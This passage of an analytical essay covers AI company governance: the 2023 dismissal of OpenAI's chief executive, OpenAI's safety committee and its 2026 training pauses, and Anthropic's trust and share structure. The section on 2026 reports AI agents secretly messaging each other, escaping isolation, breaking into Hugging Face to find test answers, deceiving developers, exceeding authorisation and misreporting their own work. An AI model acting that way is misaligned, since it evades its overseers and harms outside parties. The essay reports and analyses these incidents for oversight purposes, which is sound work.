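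That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. The blogger TheZvi, who considers Toner highly credible, writes in *OpenAI* that she disputes Sutskever's account. Either way, the directors were discussing the company's future with a competitor after the dismissal, though they could have settled on a plan before it.

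On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella announced that night that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to follow them. On Monday most of OpenAI's staff, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

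By Tuesday Altman was negotiating over who would oversee him, in consultation with Microsoft. That night OpenAI announced he would return. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to keep his seat. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner later accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman.

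### Altman's reply, the outside review and the verdict

At the trial, Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that when Molo asked whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that." He has also answered some specific complaints. For example, the directors had been surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, but he said he did not benefit from it. OpenAI said that putting the fund in his name had been a quick, temporary arrangement. That arrangement ended in 2024.

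After Altman's return, Taylor and Summers chaired a committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including Toner and McCauley, and examined more than 30,000 documents. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist in 2024 that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims, and that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

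Altman had proposed Taylor and Summers for the board while negotiating his return. The old board agreed to their appointment, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Even so, the review of Altman that the two men commissioned would carry more weight if he had played no part in choosing them.

The finding about safety is probably correct, because the people who dismissed Altman mostly agree with it. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Shear, who spoke to the directors before taking the job, wrote at the time that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, according to Fortune (2023).

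The review's finding concerns the board's motive and is easy to overinterpret. Directors who believe that the chief executive has misinformed them about safety reviews have lost their ability to oversee safety, as well as their trust in him. This could have happened even if the board and Altman agreed about every model OpenAI released, so the dismissal could matter to safety without a dispute over a dangerous model.

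The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors, because the jurors were not asked. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of discussion, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. They therefore did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders betray the charity, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, saying there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that Musk promised to appeal, calling the outcome in effect a technicality, while OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

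### Were the four directors a case of groupthink?

The directors' procedure had several of the faults on Janis's list. They discussed the dismissal only with people likely to favour it. They relied heavily on one colleague's evidence, and Sutskever recalled no conversation among them about interviewing the people named in his memo. They had no workable plan for the reaction, partly because they had misjudged it. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

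The trial evidence left open whether the directors had consulted lawyers, according to AIChief's *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?*, a summary of The Verge's courtroom reporting. Critics sometimes say the directors took no outside advice, which is unproven.

The testimony contains little sign that any of the four suppressed doubts, and a faulty procedure alone does not establish groupthink. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year before he wrote the memo, so the group did not need to persuade him. He also rarely spoke to Toner or McCauley in 2023, which makes it hard to see the four as a close-knit group. He changed his mind after the dismissal, when the company seemed to be collapsing, and said he was trying to save it.

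The secrecy also had a practical purpose. In October, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he told Altman that he supported removing her. Toner has said that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the board would have split three to three. The directors thus had reason to think that if they held a slow, open inquiry, they would lose their majority before it finished.

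The directors could have hired a law firm first and decided about Altman afterwards. The review came only after his dismissal, too late to help the directors who had voted for it. Had they commissioned one in October, they might have had interviews and documents to show to the staff and to Nadella. The main difficulty was that Altman would have known about it within days, and the directors needed every vote. They could have compromised by holding a few confidential interviews with the witnesses in the memo, which carried some risk of a leak but much less than a full investigation.

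Sutskever explained the result more simply, calling the process "rushed" and blaming the board's inexperience. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports a harsher verdict from Nadella. Nadella had an interest in blaming the old board, but Sutskever had voted with it, so their agreement makes inexperience the more convincing explanation. Polarisation may also have contributed, since the four directors leaned the same way and nobody in their discussions spoke for Altman. This can't be tested without a record of how sure each director was before those discussions.

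Some of Altman's defenders have attributed the whole affair to personal rivalry. In an email two days after the dismissal, published in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), Scott wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Rivalry may well have motivated Sutskever to act, but it explains less well why three directors who did not work at OpenAI, and so had no job there to compete for, agreed with him.

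### Why the staff signed

The letter from OpenAI's staff is weaker evidence that the board was wrong about Altman than it first appears. Employees could have signed it out of loyalty, for money, from fear, or because everyone around them was signing. Most of them had never seen the memo, so their signatures are better evidence of how they viewed Altman and the company's prospects than of whether he had misled his directors.

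Employees had a large financial motive to sign the letter. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The deal was due to close in early December, no money had changed hands, and Fortune (2023) judged it "as good as dead" without Altman. An engineer might, for example, have hoped to sell $1 million of shares and put the chance of the sale at 90% with Altman and 10% without him. Altman's return would then have been worth $800,000 to her on average, which gave her a reason to sign even if she believed everything in the memo.

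Money explains the first resignations less well. Brockman, Pachocki and the other researchers who left on Friday had secured nothing from a new employer, and quitting early put their own stakes at risk. They may have expected Altman to start a company or return quickly, but loyalty to colleagues is a natural explanation, especially as many other employees were promising to quit too by nightfall.

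Explaining the support for Altman, Toner told an interviewer in 2024 that employees were afraid to go against him because they had seen him retaliate against critics, Quartz reports. The letter was a poor measure of what frightened employees thought, because colleagues could see who had and hadn't signed. Such fear would also help explain why the directors had so little visible support inside the company. But Toner lost her board seat in the revolt, and the published evidence includes no survey or set of private messages that would show how common the fear was.

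Murati's and Sutskever's signatures are the most informative, because both had criticised Altman at length in private. Murati feared "the company completely blowing up", and Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own shares. They seem to have reasoned that if most of their colleagues would leave without Altman, keeping him out would destroy OpenAI whether or not the complaints were true. This is a kind of conformity in which people need not change their beliefs, since even a critic of Altman could sensibly join once enough others had committed themselves.

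All of these motives probably played a part, and the public evidence can't separate them for hundreds of people. But the directors should have expected most employees to side with the chief executive, because he was popular, the company was in the middle of a share sale, and the board had published no reasons for dismissing him.

### What Microsoft's offer changed

Nadella texted Altman on Saturday morning to say he had an idea. By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file on Monday. Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion.

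The revolt was already under way on Friday night, before Microsoft's offer, but the offer made the threat to leave far more credible. Hundreds of people could now move together to a company that already had the computing power they needed. Otherwise they would have had to find jobs at different companies and might have lost much of their promised wealth. It is unclear how many of them knew on Monday that Microsoft was prepared to match their shares, but Nadella had said publicly that colleagues of Altman and Brockman would be joining the two men at Microsoft.

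It also undermined the one argument that might have let the directors hold out. If OpenAI's collapse had stopped its work, a director who thought that work too dangerous under Altman could have accepted the collapse, as Toner's reported remark implies. After Sunday night, the same people would probably have continued the same work inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no vote, so the directors would have given up their oversight for very little gain in safety.

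Nadella testified that hiring the team was not his preferred outcome and that he most feared losing it to a competitor. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the announcement also spared Microsoft's shares a bad opening on Monday. These ordinary commercial motives explain Microsoft's conduct without any theory about Nadella's or Altman's personality.

Microsoft then had a say in who would replace the directors. On Tuesday, Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about candidates in a text thread. GeekWire later described the thread with most of the names restored. Scott answered with a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had objected to her and to another candidate, a former Amazon director, because of their links to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates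 Foundation, who joined the board the following year.

Summers joined the board even though Smith had called him "too risky" because he was unpredictable. Nadella pointed out that Altman had started the conversation and that the board was free to ignore it. But Microsoft, an investor with no board seat, had advised a dismissed chief executive on choosing the people who would oversee him, which was very different from what McCauley had hoped the structure would do.

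Molo asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested as directors had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors mature enough to keep it from blowing up. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. Both had a point. Experienced directors were a sensible remedy for the old board's mistakes, which were mostly in management and communication, but not for its trouble finding out how OpenAI reviewed its models.

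### Legal power without support

The directors used their authority to dismiss Altman and named two replacements in three days. But a new chief executive also needed employees who would stay and an investor who would keep supplying money and computers, and the directors had no commitment from either. By Monday, the interim chief executive they had appointed on Friday had joined the employee revolt, as had one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal.

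TheZvi argues that the dismissal would have worked if the directors, along with Murati and Sutskever, had explained their reasons from the start. More openness would surely have helped, since Nadella could not get a specific reason from the directors and employees had only a vague statement. But it may not have been enough, because the share sale would still have been in danger and Altman would have disputed the evidence, some of which Sutskever had never checked. The directors' poor information had made Altman hard to oversee, and it also left them without a solid case to publish once they had decided to remove him.

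The board might have done better to use a smaller power earlier. After ChatGPT's launch, for example, it could have required written notice of every release and had the safety committee report its decisions directly to the board. If the chief executive had ignored such a rule, the breach would have been clear, dated and easy for any employee or investor to understand. Nobody would have had to choose between Altman and the company, and delaying one model would have hurt employees much less than losing their leader in the middle of a share sale. OpenAI's safety committee has since gained the power to halt a release, which gives its members an option short of dismissing the chief executive.

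## OpenAI's safety committee and the pauses of 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI changed its legal structure and promised California's attorney general that its safety committee would keep the power to halt a release. Within a year, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI had paused training twice and cancelled a release. What the committee did about most of this is unknown.

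### How the foundation controls the company

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the restructuring, on terms recorded in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission or sell its main assets.

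The foundation's control therefore rests on its right to choose directors, which hasn't changed, and not on how much of the company it owns. Its share has probably fallen from the 26% it held at the restructuring. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the earlier owners would have kept 730/852 of the company, and the foundation's share would be 22.3%, or about $190 billion, as Not For Private Gain calculates.

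The foundation and the company share almost all their directors, which weakens the foundation's oversight. In early September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, all except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. If those nine thought the company was moving too fast, they would have to overrule a board on which they also sat. The law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with this much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

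Not For Private Gain also counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial companies that are large OpenAI customers, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. The agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide whether such a tie stops a director from counting as independent. The foundation also has a financial interest, since its grants depend on the value of its OpenAI shares.

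### What the committee can do

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was one of its first four members, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Morris (2024) reported that he left the committee that September. By February 2025, the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). The committee therefore had the power to stop a model before the restructuring, and the memorandum describes this as a power it "has and will continue to have".

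California obtained mostly protections for that power. The foundation must tell the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but may attend all of the company's board meetings and must receive the board's papers.

News reports tend to confuse the committee's power with the chief executive's. Altman or someone he designates makes release decisions, so a headline that "OpenAI" has released or shelved a model normally refers to a decision by management and is not evidence that the committee intervened.

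It is less clear whether the committee must approve a release. The framework doesn't require it, but under the memorandum, the foundation and the company were to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. This could mean that OpenAI needs the committee's consent to release any important model, or only that the committee can object before a release if it wants to. Neither the contract nor OpenAI's interpretation of which actions relate to safety and security is public.

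The best evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, he added, the committee had held up a model by asking for more data before its "final review". That phrase suggests that the committee routinely reviews important models, which would make it more active than the framework implies. Kolter also said the company had not pushed back. That could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for a delay that did the company much harm. OpenAI has not published the dates of the two requests or the reasons for them, which would help to show which explanation is right.

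Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the agreement. But its members are part-time directors with other jobs, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have had the committee in mind. Still, a committee without analysts depends on what the company's managers send it, as Boeing's safety committee did before the door plug blew out.

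### From May to July: warnings and a breach

The table lists the main decisions of 2026, who is known to have made them and what the committee is known to have done.

| Date | Decision | Who decided | The committee's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and July | Continue or restart cybersecurity tests after suspicious activity | Staff handling the incidents | None |
| July | Investigate and disclose the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI, no individual named | Oversight of the investigation |
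| August | Pause some training, then restart the largest run | OpenAI, no individual named | None |
| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | None |
| Late September | Halt work on the strongest models again | OpenAI, no individual named | None |
| 28 September | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI; its head of safety systems gave the reasons | None |

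"None" here means that no part is publicly known. The committee may have done a good deal in private.

During training runs for research models that OpenAI did not intend to release, AI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages on an internal server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May and the first unauthorised internet connection to 26 May. A team at the company noticed some of this in late May. Not For Private Gain notes that on 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". In early July the agents' activity crashed the server. Security staff repaired it, incidentally wiping the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had found another way to reach the internet.

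OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the crash did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Information was missing in the same way at NASA before the Challenger launch. But some people at OpenAI did have the information, and they seem to have treated it as ordinary trouble. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That sounds a lot like the normalisation of deviance, but a single remark can't establish how widespread the attitude was.

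Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July, after a security alert the day before, and said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI's software for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but it was not running on these tests. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

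Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. Kolter had a right to any safety information that went to the company's board, but he would have learned of the May activity this way only if somebody had recognised it as worth reporting. The committee's best-known power, over releases, was also of little use because the model mainly responsible for the breach was never going to be released. The committee oversees safety in development too, so it could have asked how test environments were isolated if it had known there was a reason to.

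After the breach, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was conducting a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". This is the only 2026 decision in which OpenAI has publicly said the committee was involved. The company published its findings on 26 August, the same day that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour. It remains unclear what the committee's oversight consisted of and whether it changed anything.

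### The August pause and the release of Astra

ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company "would pause" some training, but OpenAI's own statement that day described the two-week pause in the past tense. The largest planned run was still on hold then. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that this run had restarted on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. Altman posted that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". He meant that OpenAI would not wait for other companies, but no one outside its own management had a visible part in the decision either.

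The events of August also exposed a gap in OpenAI's rules. The Preparedness Framework contains little about how to protect a model at the Critical level, because OpenAI had planned to add those safeguards before any model got there. When Astra reached that level, the company had not revised the framework since April 2025. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. By 1 September it had worked out new safeguards, applied them and concluded that they were sufficient for release, with the same people deciding what Astra needed and whether those needs had been met.

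Not For Private Gain also complains about which of OpenAI's safety rules the law can enforce. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach of the safety framework it publishes under state law. OpenAI's framework for that purpose, the Frontier Governance Framework, mostly covers models in use outside the company. The Preparedness Framework also covers internal use, where the danger arose in 2026, but it is largely voluntary.

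There was also a report that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, but the report is disputed, and no argument about the committee should rest on it. There is stronger evidence that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July, days before the breach, and that other safety staff have left. Such departures matter because the committee depends on the company's employees for its information.

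OpenAI published two safety announcements in the week of Astra's release, and neither mentions the committee. OpenAI based its case for release partly on a test built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach. In this test, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to do what people intend.

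On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported much more worrying results. In its simulations, Astra attacked software projects without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models did, and used fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the behaviour concerning because Astra also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI's tests and the institute's measured different things, so both could be accurate. But a director who had seen only OpenAI's results would have had a more favourable view of the model than one who had seen both.

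### The second halt and the cancelled release

On 20 September another research model got out of its isolated environment during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, whereas activity before the July breach went unnoticed or misunderstood for weeks. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The response looks slow by that standard, though this alert may not have been in that category. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most powerful models while it added precautions, and disclosed the incident on 25 September.

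Three days later, news broke that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model overstepped its authorisation, was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It isn't known whether Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, or Altman made the decision, or whether the committee had asked for a delay.

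The cancellation hurt OpenAI because it came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The harm was limited, since OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. By November the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear who approved these later releases or whether the committee reviewed them. The approval of GPT-6.2 Astra is of particular interest because OpenAI had said it would build later versions on the same base model as the shelved one.

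### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped to develop the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, and later worked on testing models for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he became a director of the foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) wrongly reported that he was joining the company's board as well as the nonprofit's.

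The difference matters because both states had given OpenAI one year to reduce the overlap between the boards. Delaware asked that at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Kolter and Christiano are two such directors. California's wording differs slightly, requiring that "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed this in 2025, so on a strict reading he might not count. But California would have little reason to insist on that reading, because a newcomer with relevant expertise is probably better for oversight than an existing director who gives up one of two seats.

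Christiano is much more worried about AI than most company directors would admit. Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. These figures imply that he expects the yearly risk to grow, because a steady 4% a year would add up to only 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³). To reach 15%, the risk in the second and third years must average nearly 6% a year. He cautions that the numbers express a personal belief and do not come from a model.

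His main reason is that AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself, and progress could then outpace anyone's ability to make the results safe. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it did what the situation requires, and he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He thinks outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

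According to a footnote in the foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself "as a Senior Technical Advisor" from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. That is his title at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, so the recusal applies to his government work and he can still deal with OpenAI's models on the committee. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it also means the government loses one of its most experienced evaluators for every company's models, including those of OpenAI's competitors.

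Kolter was the committee's only specialist in machine learning until September. Christiano is now a potential ally who can follow a technical argument and has said publicly that the industry's safeguards fall short. But neither can study evidence that the company has not gathered, and Christiano's expertise would be more useful if the committee had staff who could run tests or question researchers.

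### Restraint by managers and oversight by directors

On a favourable reading, OpenAI's safeguards worked in 2026 after a bad start. The company slowed its research at considerable expense, caught the September escape within minutes, and dropped a planned release because the model was not honest enough about its own work. Jackson, who is otherwise critical, thinks the company deserves a fair bit of credit.

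Management deserves most of the credit for OpenAI's pauses in 2026, which could have happened in the same way without the safety committee. The company's leaders announced every publicly known pause as their own decision. A board committee matters most when it disagrees with management, and no such disagreement is known from the summer or autumn. Kolter's two formal delays are the only firm evidence that directors have held back a model, and he described them before any of these events came to light.

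Commercial motives can also explain much of the restraint. OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and another break-in would alarm investors, customers and regulators. Altman had also endorsed a call that month for the industry to slow down, and a reckless release would have looked hypocritical. A pause made for such reasons protects the public just as well while those reasons last. But when a competitor is ahead and the danger is less visible, the same motives could favour release.

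Jackson makes the more basic objection that no private company should decide whether its own potentially dangerous product is safe enough to sell, even if it decides well. The UK institute's results on Astra support this, since outside testers found something that OpenAI's published tests had not. The history of the Critical safeguards also supports it, since OpenAI both wrote and assessed them. The objection applies to the committee too. Its members are more independent than Altman, but they are directors of the foundation that owns a large part of the company, and outsiders cannot check their reasoning.

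The complaint that OpenAI disclosed incidents late applies to some incidents more than others. In the Hugging Face case, it published within a day of learning that its models were responsible, but it took too long to find out. It disclosed the September escape after five days. The worst case is Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into government medical data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened in June and the government heard of it only in September. Jackson writes that the company seemingly did not bother to tell officials for weeks. It matters whether the committee knew during that time, because a director bound to consider only the mission would have had no good reason to keep quiet.

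OpenAI could settle some of these doubts by publishing the dates on which the committee reviewed, delayed or approved each model. It could include them in the public report on progress towards its mission that its agreement with California requires every year. The dates would reveal few trade secrets, and they would let outsiders tell whether a pause came from managers' own restraint or from the directors' oversight.

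### What foundations do differently as owners

OpenAI's structure is unusual in America, but nonprofit control of a business is an old idea. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard explanation of nonprofits in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). He argued that nonprofits are defined by a ban on paying out profits to the people who control them. This ban is useful when customers cannot judge the quality of what they are getting, as with a charity that sends food abroad, because nobody in charge can pocket the savings from doing the job badly.

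The safety of an AI model is a good example of quality that customers can't judge. But the ban on paying out profits applies only to OpenAI's foundation. The company beneath it has investors who expect a return and employees who own shares, and both gain when the company saves money on safety. Hansmann's argument therefore supports OpenAI's structure only as far as the foundation really directs the company.

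Closer parallels exist in northern Europe, where foundations control large companies such as the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Part of the difference may come from selection, since founders tend to leave a company to a foundation once it is already successful. The study is also about patience, which doesn't necessarily make an owner careful. Still, an owner that doesn't need to sell its shares should find it easier to accept a delay.

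OpenAI needs more outside money than these companies do. A brewery can fund its growth from profits, whereas OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round and may soon have public shareholders. Although the foundation can appoint every director, it may still find, as the old board did in 2023, that the company cannot do without people who have no vote.

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) examined more than a hundred Danish companies and measured "managerial distance", or how separate a foundation's board is from the company it owns. Companies with greater distance performed better. One likely reason is that directors who don't help run a business can judge it more objectively. The study measured financial performance, and safety could follow a different pattern, but the reasoning carries over well. By this measure, OpenAI's foundation is very close to its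 company. Even after Christiano's appointment, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board.

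## Anthropic's trust, its co-founders and its changed safety policy

Anthropic keeps its overseers further from the company than OpenAI does. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has the most say in who sits on the board, and none of the trustees is a director. Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of the charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it couldn't.

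The structure Israel described has since changed. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise, gave its founders a controlling vote and sold shares to the public. The trust existed throughout, so these events are some evidence of how much difference such a body makes.

### Two special shares

Anthropic explained who would control the company in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October. The trust holds the only "Class T" share, which earns no money and has no vote on ordinary shareholder matters. The share lets the trust elect and remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the seven-member board.

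Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They also cannot dismiss the chief executive and would have to choose directors willing to do it, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They do get advance notice of some important actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. This notice gives the trustees time to object through the directors they chose.

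The founders' power comes from a single "Class F" share, which belongs to a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Founder LLC's members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote, so any four can decide how to use the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

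The founders own a much smaller share of the company than they control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million ordinary shares for each of them, or about 1.7 billion in all. At the $83 that investors paid in November, these were worth about $141 billion, roughly 9% of the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported before the sale. The founders' 50.1% of the votes is fixed, so they keep it however many new shares Anthropic sells, and they can give away the 80% of their wealth that they have pledged to charity without losing any votes.

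Outside shareholders could have the deciding vote if the founders disagreed. When no majority of founders agrees, the votes of their Class F share are generally divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. Suppose one founder had left, the other six split three to three, and 70% of the ordinary votes favoured a proposal. The Class F votes would then also split 70 to 30, and the proposal would pass.

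| Who holds the power | Role in choosing the board | How the power can end or change |
|---|---|---|
| The trust (Class T share) | Elects three directors and nominates a fourth | No end date, but founders and employees together can overrule it |
| The founders (Class F share) | Decide the election of the other three | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days |
| Employees (Class E shares) | None; they vote on a few specified matters | Depends on rules for those matters |
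| Public investors (Class A shares) | Vote on the same three seats as the founders, with 49.9% | Would gain influence if the founders' share ended |

### The seventh director

According to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove that person. Many accounts, including Stokel-Walker's and a Wall Street Journal article republished as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), say that the trust chooses four directors. This was accurate before the share sale but is now too simple.

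The trust therefore has three secure seats, one short of a majority. Suppose the trustees thought Dario Amodei was releasing models too fast and wanted the board to stop him. They could replace their three directors with people who agreed, but they would still need a fourth vote. It would most likely come from the seventh director, whom a founder-controlled committee had accepted and whom the trust could not replace alone. The founders need that director's vote too, and they can't pick a candidate without the trust. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

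Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but Nasdaq exempts companies whose boards are controlled by someone else. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board, and KSL reports that the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, on the nominating committee. That committee can refuse the trust's fourth choice of director.

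An empty board seat could lead to tied votes. Under the rules before the share sale, the chief executive broke any tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, a three-to-three split over releasing a model would leave the decision to Amodei. He could not break a tie over his own dismissal, because he would have a conflict.

The trust has been slow to fill its seats. It was due to gain the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. But its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, was joining the board. That majority lasted less than seven weeks. In May, Jay Kreps, a software executive and another of the trust's appointees, resigned, which left it with three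 of the six remaining directors. His seat was still empty in early October.

Nothing suggests that the founders caused the delay before April, since the trust could have chosen more directors earlier. Good candidates may be hard to find, because many people who understand AI have a stake in a developer or work with one. Still, the trust gave up influence by leaving seats empty that it could have filled.

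### How the trust could lose its power

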